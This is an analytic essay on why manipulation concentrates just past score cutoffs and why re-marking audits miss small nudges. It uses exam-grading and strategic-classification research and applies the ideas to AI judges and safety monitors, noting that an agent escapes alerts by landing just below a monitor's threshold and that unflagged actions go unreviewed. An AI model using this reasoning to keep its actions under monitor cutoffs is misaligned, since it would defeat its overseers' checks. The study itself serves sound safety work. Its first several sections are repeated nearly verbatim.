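# Why manipulation concentrates near decision thresholds and when audits miss it

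## Scores, cutoffs and two kinds of audit

Many institutions make yes-or-no decisions by comparing a score with a fixed cutoff. Exam boards do this with pass marks, and companies that run AI systems do it with automatic scores for how good an answer is or how harmful an action looks. A very small change in a score can change the decision only when the score is close to the cutoff.

Suppose an exam is scored from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 65. One candidate has 64 and another has 40. The marker has some discretion over the essay questions, where a fair reader could give a point more or less. One extra point would turn the first candidate's fail into a pass. The second candidate would still fail with 41 and would need 25 extra points to pass, more than any reading of the essays could justify.

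The *cutoff* is the score at which the decision changes, here 65. The *margin* is the distance between a case and the cutoff: 1 point for the first candidate, 25 for the second. A *nudge* is a small change to a score, or to whatever the marker is scoring, just large enough to carry a case across the cutoff. The extra essay point is therefore a nudge for the candidate on 64 but not for the candidate on 40. Real marking schemes are often coarser than this. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, reports that one more essay point typically adds four points to the final score in the English paper of New York's high-school exit exams, which also have a cutoff at 65. A script on 63 would then move to 67, two points above the cutoff.

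Two competent markers often disagree honestly about the same essay. This is *marking noise*. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, measured it for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, by subtracting the final mark for an answer from the mark that a first examiner gave independently. From about 16.4 million marking events in the summer 2017 exams, they estimated a candidate's chance of receiving the "definitive" grade, the one that follows from the senior examiners' marks. It was 0.96 in a mathematics qualification and 0.52 in one in English language and literature. The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because it treats one mark as the only right one, when some answers deserve either of two. In every qualification, the chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95. So honest disagreement mostly changes the grades of candidates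 who were near a grade boundary anyway.

A *large shift* is a change to a score many times larger than marking noise. If two honest markers of a paper usually give scores within two or three points of each other, raising a script from 40 to 65 is a large shift. The number of points required depends on the paper, since a five-point change might seem normal in an essay subject and very odd in mathematics.

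Dee and colleagues put the pieces together in one line. A student's recorded score is

score = s* + ξ + φ

where s* is the score that unbiased graders would give on average, ξ (xi) is luck, and φ (phi) is the grader's bias. Luck covers good guesses, questions that happen to match what the school taught, and ordinary grading error, so marking noise is one part of it. Bias can depend on who the student is, on what the grader stands to gain, and on where the cutoff lies. Manipulation enters only through φ. An auditor's difficulty is that the record holds nothing but the sum.

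### Checking cases and checking patterns

A *case audit* re-examines individual cases. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes several kinds that English exam boards run. For on-screen marking, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a mark for each. Most boards then mix these "seeds" at random into an examiner's ordinary work, without the examiner knowing. An examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may review the earlier marking. For paper scripts, examiners send samples to a senior colleague. Where teachers mark their own students' coursework, the board checks a sample and adjusts the marks if the school has been too generous or too strict.

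Rhead and colleagues report that seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's allocation. An examiner whose mark on a seed falls within a set tolerance carries on marking. The boards can hardly avoid allowing some tolerance, because honest markers differ, but it means the audit does not respond to errors within that range.

Suppose the marker has raised the first candidate's score from 64 to 65, and a second marker rereads the script and gives it 64. Honest markers routinely differ by one point, so the auditor has no grounds for complaint. If the marker had raised the other candidate's score from 40 to 65, the second marker would give a score near 40, and somebody would have to explain the difference.

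A *distribution audit* examines the pattern of many scores together. Suppose that a smooth curve through a year's results would put about 1,000 scripts at 64 and about 1,000 at 65, but the actual counts are 600 and 1,400. Economists call this shortage just below a cutoff and excess at or just above it *bunching*. Honest marking errors alone would not produce it, since they go in both directions and have no connection with the cutoff of 65. The auditor can conclude that markers pushed roughly 400 scripts over the line, but cannot tell which of the 1,400 they were.

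So a second marker can miss a small nudge that shows up clearly in the distribution of scores, if enough markers give it. A large shift in a single script is easier to catch by re-marking. When one script goes from 40 to 65, it adds a single case to a pile of a thousand and the curve barely moves, but a second marker who happens to draw that script will catch it at once. Distribution audits also miss graders who are equally generous at every score, a limitation Dee and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. The curve then stays smooth, and the scores look just as they would if the students were better.

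What an audit can find also depends on who chooses the cases. Candidates can challenge a grade and ask for a review, and Tes, the British education magazine, notes that these challenges cluster just below grade boundaries. Candidates who narrowly passed have no reason to pay the fee. Reviews on request are therefore poorly suited to finding undeserved passes, because they mostly cover scripts below the cutoff. Random samples include scripts from both sides, but only a small share of the total.

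### AI evaluators and monitors

An *AI evaluator*, or AI judge, is an AI model that judges outputs, often those of another model. It receives instructions, the answer or conversation to be judged, and sometimes a reference answer, and it usually returns a number. OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents a tool the company is now retiring, gives an example in which the evaluator compares an answer with a reference and returns 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 otherwise. A separate pass threshold, set at 0.5, turns the number into a pass or a fail. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name for testing how AI models behave. Its judge model reads the whole record of a conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows some behaviour, such as sabotage or flattery of a user's delusions. The headline figure is the share of conversations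 that score 7 or more, so a 6 counts the same as a 1.

AI evaluators' marking can be noisy too. When Gupta and colleagues had judge models score the same conversations five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Consistent scores can still be wrong. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed with the human scores most consistently in the lowest and highest ranges. Anthropic, the AI company behind Bloom, finds this reassuring because it often uses a threshold to decide whether a behaviour is present. But this is only partly reassuring, because the middle range, from 4 to 6, was right beside the cutoff, where a small error can change the verdict.

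Some judges give a verdict without a score. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that had to answer either "safe" or "unsafe". The cutoff is then somewhere inside the model, and nobody can tell from the verdict how close an answer came to it.

A *monitor* watches an AI system at work, gives each action or output a suspicion score, and raises an alert when the score goes above a cutoff. Some monitors are language models that read a record of what an agent did. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software. In the instructions for such a monitor in *Back to Basics* (2026), 0 means certainty that nothing suspicious happened, 50 means complete uncertainty, and the score can be read as the probability of misbehaviour. Other monitors use the numbers that the AI model computes internally as it writes, instead of the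 text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces a harm score between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags the conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the cutoff. An alert may block a request or summon a human reviewer, but it does not establish guilt. In *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide to a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation, a flag means the agent's actions need review.

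A monitor's cutoff is like an exam's, except that the favourable side is the lower one. An exam candidate gains when their score rises from 64 to 65, whereas an agent avoids an alert when its score falls from just above the cutoff to just below it.

Operators mostly set the cutoff where the number of false alarms becomes tolerable, rather than at the point where actions become harmful. Nearly all the traffic through a popular AI service is harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms, and Alfano and colleagues point out that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. They therefore set their cutoff so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless records. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google's researchers chose cutoffs that minimised a weighted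 sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

The practice is common in computer security. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for intruders who search a company's directory of users and machines. One setting catches as many malicious searches as possible while averaging less than one false alarm per customer per day. The strictest setting minimizes false alarms while allowing the detector to miss up to 70% of malicious searches.

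Fewer false alarms generally mean more misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a two-stage check on a coding agent's actions. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of those in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding a second, more careful look at whatever the first had blocked cut the false alarms to 0.4%, and the misses rose to 17%. (The miss rates rest on only 52 real cases, so they are rough.)

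Some harmful actions will therefore score below the cutoff even if nobody has manipulated anything, and people are least likely to look at those actions. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review. That is fewer than one session in ten thousand. Where people review only what the monitor flags, actions that score below the cutoff don't get a case audit.

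### How a score comes to lie just past a cutoff

A marker may record a 65 honestly or dishonestly. The clearest dishonest case is deliberate manipulation, in which the marker knows that the candidate failed but records a pass anyway, perhaps as a favour or to improve the school's results.

Well-meant leniency is harder to classify. A teacher sees a 64, thinks about what failing will do to the student, and goes back through the essay looking for a point. Dee and colleagues argue that such "altruism" was an important motive in New York. The teacher might well say that the first mark was too harsh and that the second corrects it. Dee and colleagues answer that such a teacher corrects only the errors that hurt the student, and stops once the student has passed, which is still manipulation. They seem right to me for the purpose of measurement, or at least nobody could tell the kind teacher from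 the corrupt one by reading the scores. The motive still matters for the remedy, because a threat of dismissal suits the corrupt teacher better than the kind one.

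## Scores, cutoffs and two kinds of audit

Many institutions make yes-or-no decisions by comparing a score with a fixed cutoff. Exam boards do this with pass marks, and companies that run AI systems do it with automatic scores for how good an answer is or how harmful an action looks. Under any such rule, a very small change in a score can change the decision only if the score is already close to the cutoff.

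In an exam scored from 0 to 100 with a pass mark of 65, one candidate has 64 and another has 40. The marker has some discretion over the essay questions, where a fair reader could give a point more or less. One extra point would pass the first candidate, but the second would need 25, which no fair reading of the essays could justify.

The *cutoff* is the score at which the decision changes, here 65. The *margin* is the distance between a case's score and the cutoff, which is 1 point for the first candidate and 25 for the second. A *nudge* is a small change to a score, or to the work behind it, just large enough to carry a case across the cutoff. The extra essay point is a nudge for the candidate on 64 but not for the candidate on 40. Real marking schemes are often coarser. In the English paper of New York's high-school exit exams, which also have a cutoff at 65, one more essay point typically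 adds four points to the final score, according to Dee, Dobbie and colleagues in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. A script on 63 would then move to 67, two points above the cutoff.

Competent markers often honestly disagree about the mark an essay should get, and this disagreement is called *marking noise*. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira measured it for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, by subtracting the final mark for an answer from the mark that a first examiner gave independently. They used about 16.4 million marking events from the summer 2017 exams to estimate a candidate's chance of receiving the "definitive" grade, the one that follows from the senior examiners' marks. That chance was 0.96 in a mathematics qualification and 0.52 in one in English language and literature. The second figure is less alarming than it looks because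 it treats only one mark as right, when some answers could fairly earn either of two. In every qualification, the chance of receiving the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95, so honest disagreement rarely moves a candidate by more than one grade.

A *large shift* is a score change many times larger than marking noise. If two honest markers of a paper usually agree to within two or three points, raising a script from 40 to 65 is a large shift. The number of points that counts as large depends on the paper, since a five-point change might seem ordinary in an essay subject and very odd in mathematics.

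Dee and colleagues put the pieces together in one line. A student's recorded score is

score = s* + ξ + φ

where s* is the score that unbiased graders would give on average, ξ (xi) is luck, and φ (phi) is the grader's bias. Luck covers good guesses, questions that happen to match what the school taught, and ordinary grading error, so marking noise is one part of it. Bias can depend on who the student is, on what the grader stands to gain, and on where the cutoff lies. A grader's manipulation enters only through φ. An auditor's difficulty is that the record holds nothing but the sum.

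### Checking cases and checking patterns

A *case audit* re-examines individual cases. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes several kinds that English exam boards run. For on-screen marking, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree a mark for each. Most boards then mix these "seeds" at random into an examiner's ordinary work, without the examiner knowing. An examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may recheck their earlier marking. For paper scripts, examiners send samples to a senior colleague. Where teachers mark their own students' coursework, the board checks a sample and adjusts the marks if the school has been too generous or too strict.

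Rhead and colleagues report that seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's allocation. The check has a tolerance, and an examiner whose mark falls within it carries on marking. The boards could hardly do without this tolerance, because honest markers differ, but it also means that the audit does not react to errors below a certain size.

Suppose the marker has raised the first candidate's score from 64 to 65, and a second marker rereads the script and gives it 64. Honest markers routinely differ by one point, so the auditor has no grounds for complaint. If the marker had instead raised the other candidate's score from 40 to 65, the second marker would have given a score near 40, and someone would have to explain a difference of about 25 points.

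A *distribution audit* looks at the pattern of many scores together. Suppose a smooth curve through a year's results would put about 1,000 scripts on 64 and about 1,000 on 65, but the records show 600 and 1,400. Economists use the term *bunching* for this pattern of too few cases just below a cutoff and too many at or just above it. Honest marking errors alone would not produce it, because they run in both directions and are unrelated to the number 65. The auditor can estimate that markers raised roughly 400 scripts to the cutoff, but cannot tell which of the 1,400 they were.

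A small nudge can therefore escape a second marker but show up in the score distribution, if enough markers give it. The reverse is nearly true of a large shift. Raising one script from 40 to 65 adds a single case to a pile of a thousand and barely moves the curve, but a second marker who happens to draw that script will catch it at once. Distribution audits also miss generosity that is equal at every score, a limit that Dee and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. The curve stays smooth, and the results look the same as if the students were better.

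It also matters who chooses the cases. Candidates can challenge a grade for a fee, and Tes, the British education magazine, notes that these challenges cluster just below grade boundaries. A candidate who narrowly failed has much more reason to pay than one who narrowly passed. Reviews on request therefore mostly examine scripts below the cutoff, where there are no undeserved passes to find. Random samples include scripts from both sides, but they cover only a small share of the total.

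### AI evaluators and monitors

An *AI evaluator*, or AI judge, is an AI model that scores or judges outputs, often those of another model. It takes a set of instructions, an answer or a conversation, and sometimes a reference answer for comparison, and it usually returns a number. In an example from OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a tool that the company is now retiring, the evaluator returns 1 if an answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the meaning is similar and 0 otherwise. A separate pass threshold, set at 0.5, turns the number into a pass or a fail. In Bloom, a tool for testing how AI models behave, a judge model reads the whole record of a conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly some behaviour, such as sabotage, appears in it (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). The headline figure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more, so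 a 6 counts the same as a 1.

AI evaluators' scores can be noisy too. When Gupta and colleagues had judge models score the same conversations five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. A judge that scores consistently may still be wrong. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed with the human scores most consistently in the lowest and highest ranges. Anthropic, the AI company behind Bloom, considers agreement at the extremes most important because it often uses a threshold to decide whether a behaviour is present. But the middle range, from 4 to 6, was right beside the cutoff, where a small error can change the verdict.

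Some judges give no number. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested judges that had to return either "safe" or "unsafe". The cutoff then lies somewhere inside the model, and nobody can read off how close an answer came to it.

A *monitor* gives each action or output of an AI system a suspicion score and raises an alert when the score exceeds a cutoff. Some monitors are language models that read a record of what an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software) did. *Back to Basics* (2026) suggests that such a monitor treat its score as the probability of misbehaviour, with 0 meaning certainty that nothing suspicious happened and 50 meaning no idea. Other monitors use the numbers that the AI model computes internally as it writes, instead of the text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe one they built in *Monitoring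 Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It produces a harm score between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags the conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the cutoff. An alert may block a request or summon a human reviewer, but it does not establish misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the guide to a monitor that can stop an agent's conversation, tells customers that a flag means the agent's actions need review.

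A monitor's cutoff works like an exam's pass mark, except that the favourable side is the lower one. An exam candidate gains by moving up from 64 to 65, whereas an agent avoids an alert by moving down from just above the cutoff to just below it.

Operators usually set the cutoff where the number of false alarms becomes tolerable, rather than where actions become harmful. Most of the traffic through a popular AI service is harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms, and Alfano and colleagues point out that blocking too many conversations makes a service unusable. They therefore set their cutoff so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of a set of challenging but harmless records. At that setting, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes cutoffs that minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses,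 with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

The practice is common in computer security. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for intruders who search a company's directory of users and machines. One setting catches as many malicious searches as possible while averaging less than one false alarm per customer per day. The strictest setting minimizes false alarms while still catching at least 30% of malicious searches, so it may miss up to 70%.

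Fewer false alarms generally mean more misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a two-stage check on a coding agent's actions. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of those in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding a second, more careful look at whatever the first had blocked cut the false alarms to 0.4%, and the misses rose to 17%. (The miss rates rest on only 52 real cases, so they are rough.)

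Some harmful actions will therefore score below the cutoff even if nobody has manipulated anything, and these are also the actions people are least likely to look at. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review. That is at most about one session in ten thousand. Where people review only what the monitor flags, the cutoff also determines which cases get a case audit.

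### How a score comes to lie just past a cutoff

A score of 65 may have been recorded innocently or improperly. The clearest improper case is deliberate manipulation, where the marker knows that the candidate failed but records a pass, perhaps as a favour or to improve the school's results.

Well-meant leniency is harder to classify. A teacher sees a 64, worries about how failing will affect the student, and rereads the essay looking for another point. Dee and colleagues argue that such "altruism" was an important motive in New York. The teacher might say that the first mark was too harsh and the second corrects it. Dee and colleagues respond that this teacher corrects only the errors that hurt the student, and stops once the student has passed, which is still manipulation. This is hard to dispute as a point about measurement, because nobody could tell the kind teacher from the corrupt one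 by reading the scores. The motive still matters when choosing a remedy, since a threat of dismissal suits the corrupt teacher better than the kind one.

Honest effort can also be aimed at the cutoff. Students work to pass, and some teachers concentrate on the students who are close to passing. This raises s* itself, and the marker has done nothing wrong. Such effort seldom produces a spike at exactly 65, at least in New York, where only the graders have the chart that converts raw points into final scores, so students cannot aim at a particular number. Extra lessons might take one student from 62 to 66 and another from 62 to 71. But if people can retake an exam until they pass, and then stop, honest scores may also pile up past the cutoff, so Dee and colleagues count only each student's first attempt. A developer who keeps revising an AI system's answers until an evaluator passes them could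 produce the same pattern.

A nudge is a small change, such as when a marker adds a point to an essay or someone alters an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it (an *adversarial example*). The candidate on 64 suggests that nudges may be both easier to achieve than large shifts and harder to detect. Whether they are easier depends on what a marker gains and loses by giving each extra point, and whether they are harder to detect depends on the audit.

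## Why a manipulator stops at the cutoff

A teacher who wants to help a failing student could add one point or twenty. Diamond and Persson (2016), in *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests*, model this choice for teachers who marked Sweden's national maths test. The teacher in their model gains something if the student passes, but loses more with every point added. The teacher therefore adds either nothing or exactly the points the student lacks, and doesn't help students who score below a certain level.

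Write r for the score the student earned, p for the pass mark and Δ (delta) for the points the teacher adds. The teacher's payoff is

payoff = β × t − c(Δ)

where t is 1 if r + Δ is at least p, and 0 otherwise. β (beta) is what the pass is worth to the teacher, who may feel for the student or may have a head teacher who wants good results. c(Δ) is the cost of adding Δ points. It rises with every point and it is convex, meaning that each further point costs more than the one before. Diamond and Persson give two reasons for this. The Swedish test awards some points for clarity or for partly finished work, so a generous marker can find a few points there, but finding many more would mean giving credit for plainly wrong answers. A large addition is also harder to justify if someone audits the school.

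Each added point has a downside for the teacher, and the only benefit, β, comes from turning a fail into a pass. The teacher therefore adds nothing to the score of a student who has already passed. For a student who has failed, adding too few points to reach the pass mark brings no benefit, and going beyond the mark brings the same β as landing exactly on it, but with a greater downside. So the teacher adds either nothing or exactly p − r, the number of points the student is missing.

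The teacher lifts the student if β is at least c(p − r). The value of the pass is the same for any shortfall, but the cost of supplying it grows with the shortfall. A teacher who would lift a student from 61 would therefore also lift that student from 62, 63 or 64. Further down, the cost exceeds β and the teacher leaves the score alone. The *manipulable range* is the band between the lowest score from which the teacher would lift a student and the cutoff.

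Both β and the cost can differ from student to student. In Diamond and Persson's example the pass mark is 20, and a teacher would raise Anna to a pass if she scored at least 16, but Ben only if he scored at least 18. If both score 17, Anna passes and Ben fails. A school's manipulable range starts at the lowest score that any of its teachers would raise to a pass for any student. The bottom of the range therefore depends on the most generous teacher and that teacher's most favoured student, and most students who score near it may get no help.

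Suppose the pass mark is 65, a pass is worth 25 to the teacher, and adding Δ points to a score costs the teacher Δ². Adding 5 points costs 25, exactly what the pass is worth, and Diamond and Persson assume the teacher raises the score in a tie. Adding 6 points costs 36, more than the pass is worth. The teacher therefore raises every score from 60 to 64 to exactly 65 and leaves a 59 unchanged.

Both proofs need only a cost that rises with the number of points added, whether or not it is convex. Convexity does affect how much the manipulable range widens when more is at stake. If the pass became worth 100 instead of 25, the teacher in the example would reach 10 points below the cutoff instead of 5. With a flat cost of 5 per point, the range would grow from 5 points to 20. If Diamond and Persson are right that points get harder to find, high stakes alone won't spread manipulation very far from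 the cutoff.

### Audits with penalties that grow with size

Now suppose an exam board re-marks a sample of scripts. A larger addition is easier to spot and harder to excuse, so let the teacher's expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the punishment) be 0.75Δ². The teacher's total loss from adding Δ points is then 1.75Δ². Setting this equal to 25 gives √(25/1.75), or about 3.8 points, so the reach is 3 because the teacher can add only whole points.

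| Points short of 65 | Cost without the audit | Cost with the audit | Without the audit, the teacher | With the audit, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 | adds 1 | adds 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | adds 2 | adds 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 15.75 | adds 3 | adds 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 28 | adds 4 | adds nothing |
| 5 | 25 | 43.75 | adds 5 | adds nothing |
| 6 | 36 | 63 | adds nothing | adds nothing |

Suppose 200 students earn each score. Before the audit, teachers lift 1,000 students by an average of 3 points. Afterwards, they lift 600 by an average of 2 points. The board has usefully cut the number of manipulated scores by 40%, but it has not prevented any one-point additions. There are still 200 of those, and their share of all manipulated scores has risen from a fifth to a third.

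A one-point addition carries an expected penalty of only 0.75, against a net gain of 24. To deter it, the board would have to multiply every penalty by more than 32. Even that would fail if the audit has a tolerance, as the English boards' checks on their examiners do, because the expected penalty within the tolerance is zero and remains zero when multiplied. With a tolerance of 2 points and a ruinous penalty beyond it, teachers would add no more than 2 points.

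An expected penalty of about 10.7 for any manipulation, regardless of size, would give the same reach of 3.8 points. But it would reduce the gain from a one-point addition much more than a penalty that depends on size, and raising it to just over 24 would end manipulation altogether. To impose such a penalty, the board would need an audit as likely to catch a one-point change as a five-point change, and re-marking falls far short of that.

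An audit that punishes larger shifts more heavily reduces manipulation, but the shifts that remain are smaller and end closer to the cutoff. If a board introduces such an audit and then finds only small discrepancies, it can conclude that large shifts have become rare, but not that small ones have.

### The same choice in strategic classification

*Strategic classification* is the theory of people who change their features, meaning whatever a decision-maker can observe about them, to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may change their features, at a cost, before receiving the verdict. The Jury wants the verdict to match what the Contestant deserved before any change. In the paper's opening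 example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it selects pupils by the number of books in their homes. Parents can then improve their child's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues score a rejection as −1 and an acceptance as +1, so a Contestant who turns a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. The Contestant moves only if some accepted point has a cost below 2, and then moves to the one with the lowest cost. This is the teacher's rule with 2 in place of β, except that ties go the other way. The cost can be lost value rather than effort. For example, a spammer who deletes a link to malware may get past the filter, but the delivered message is worth less to them.

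Later papers show that the result depends little on the exact cost of manipulation. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) derives the same band of manipulators with a cost proportional to distance. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) needs only a smooth cost that always rises. Everyone within a fixed distance below the cutoff moves exactly to it, and nobody else moves.

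Zuo and Khalili prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed cutoff treats almost identical people differently at the lower edge of the band. Someone just inside the band gives up almost the full value of acceptance to get in, while someone just outside doesn't manipulate and is rejected. In the exam example, manipulation moves the line from 65 down to 60 but leaves it just as sharp, so a student on 60 passes and a student on 59 fails.

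Balcan and Beyhaghi (2025) use this all-or-nothing choice in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* to design an algorithm that learns a decision rule while paying experts to label as few cases as possible. It gets labels only for cases the current rule rejects, because people who would fail anyway have no reason to change their features. In the exam example, a recorded 58 is therefore honest, while a recorded 65 may not be.

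If the Jury knows what manipulation costs, it can allow for it. Hardt and colleagues show that when the cost depends only on where the Contestant starts and ends up, like the price of the extra books, the Jury can come close to the best possible result with a single threshold, shifted to allow for how far people can raise their scores. In the exam example, the board would raise the pass mark to 70. Teachers would then lift everyone on 65 to 69 up to 70 but couldn't lift students below 65 that far, so every student who passed would have deserved to.

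Raising the cutoff to offset manipulation also fails a student on 67 whose teacher is honest. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, object to stricter rules for this reason, since the institution gains at the expense of the people it judges. The easier manipulation is, the further the cutoff has to move. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulations where the institution may also decline to decide. The size of the move also depends on an estimate of how hard manipulation is, which may change. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers a firm whose first round of decisions changes how hard manipulation is in the second round, by an amount the firm cannot predict exactly.

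### Cheating or studying

The manipulation described so far makes nobody better at maths. But people can also respond to a cutoff by improving, and sometimes the same action both improves them and makes them look better on paper. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) gives the example of coursework, which can raise a student's record and leave them better prepared.

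When students can either cheat or study, their choice depends on how much effort each takes. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, assume that both raise the score point for point and that cheating takes less effort per point. In a single test, cheating is then the easier option however far a student is from the cutoff. A student 2 points short and a student 20 points short will both cheat, if they do anything at all.

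In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) instead assume that each action has a fixed cost and an uncertain gain in score. Manipulation costs less, and improvement tends to raise scores more. Suppose passing is worth 1, cheating costs 0.1 and adds anything from 0 to 10 points with equal likelihood, and studying costs 0.4 and adds anything from 10 to 20 points with equal likelihood. A student who is 2 points short passes with probability 0.8 by cheating, for a net gain of 0.7. Studying guarantees a pass but nets only 0.6, so this student cheats. A student who is 5 points short nets 0.4 by cheating and 0.6 by studying, so this student studies. With these numbers, students cheat if they are less than 3 points short, study if they are between 3 and 16 points short, and do neither if they are further away.

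People further from the cutoff choose differently depending on how much effort each option takes, and if studying takes enough effort, nobody studies. But in every case that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh describe, the people nearest the cutoff choose manipulation, which takes little effort but might fail, over improvement, which takes more effort but would surely have worked. This is uncomfortable for an institution because these people needed the least improvement. As a possible parallel, they mention that students who cheat typically have higher grade averages. I would not put much weight on that, since a student with a high average isn't necessarily just short of any cutoff.

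They also find that a firm sets a higher cutoff if it expects manipulation. Under their assumptions, fewer unqualified people get in by manipulating, and more people improve if improvement is feasible. More qualified people also manipulate, because the higher cutoff would otherwise exclude them.

A series of tests can make studying a better strategy than cheating, even when cheating takes less effort per point. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a student who passes one test moves up to a harder one with a larger reward. What the student learns carries over, with some forgetting, but points gained by cheating do not, so the student must cheat again to regain them at the next test. If each test is only a little harder than the last, a student who never cheats can do better in the long run than one who never studies. A badly designed series instead favors cheating, and a completely unqualified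 person can cheat their way to a very high level.

### When the assumptions fail

The argument that a manipulator will stop exactly at the cutoff holds only if the payoff jumps there, larger changes have greater downsides, and the manipulator knows where the cutoff is and can control the score well enough to land on it. In practice, at least one of these conditions often isn't met.

The jump in the payoff was realistic in Sweden, where students learned their letter grade on the test but not their points, so a point that did not change the letter was worth nothing to them. Suppose instead that every extra point is worth 6 to the teacher wherever it falls, perhaps because the school publishes its average score. If adding Δ points to a script still costs Δ², the teacher does best by adding 3 points to every script. This moves the whole distribution up by 3, which a distribution audit misses.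 A developer similarly creates a smooth payoff by rewarding an AI model for every fraction of a point from an AI evaluator, and a jump by rewarding only passes.

The two kinds can also occur together. If each point is worth 6 and a pass is worth a further 25, the teacher raises every score from 57 to 62 to exactly 65 and adds 3 points to every other score. A distribution audit would detect only the cluster at 65.

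The effort and risk of manipulation may not grow with the size of the change. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and a clerk can alter exam records, with any false entry taking 10 units of effort and risk. A pass is worth 25 units, so the clerk gains 15 by passing any failing student, whether the student scored 64 or 40. The clerk also has no reason to enter 65 rather than 80. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) uses a model of this type, in which a change is either possible or impossible and its size doesn't matter, so any accepted point within reach will do. When effort and risk don't depend on size at all, manipulation doesn't gather near the cutoff, and an auditor would find large shifts scattered across the scale.

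If the exam board now introduces its re-marking, with the same expected penalty of 0.75Δ², the clerk's cost becomes 10 + 0.75Δ², which stays below 25 only for increases of up to about 4.5 points. The clerk stops passing students who scored 40 and raises only scores of 61 to 64, entering exactly 65 for each. The audit itself causes this concentration at the cutoff. Bunching can therefore be a sign that people fear a case audit, and its absence is little evidence against manipulation where nobody checks.

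Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's students also face a fixed cost, but their cheating stays close to the cutoff because they cannot choose how many points they gain, so their chance of success falls with distance from the cutoff. Either a rising cost or falling odds will keep manipulation near the cutoff, but the clerk faced neither before the audit.

Manipulators also have to know the cutoff. Swedish teachers knew it because it was printed on their grading sheet, but students did not, and it changed from year to year. Suppose that the pass mark is 65 and that a teacher, with β at 25 and no audit, believes it is 63. The teacher raises scores of 58 to 62 up to 63, which is still a fail, and leaves students on 63 and 64 alone, thinking they have passed. If the teacher believes the pass mark is 67, they raise scores of 62 to 66 up to 67. Two of those five scores were already passes, and the other three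 are raised further than necessary, while students on 60 and 61, whom the teacher could have raised to a pass, get nothing. Scores therefore pile up where the teacher thinks the cutoff is, at 63 or 67.

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, derive the same set of errors for applicants who misjudge how much each feature counts. They also ran an online study in which 100 people, who were shown the true weights, divided ten hours of preparation among parts of a college application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 people found the best division, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. Participants were trying to maximize a score rather than reach a cutoff, so the study is only indirect evidence about missing one. Still, it suggests that publishing a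 rule doesn't ensure that people respond to it precisely.

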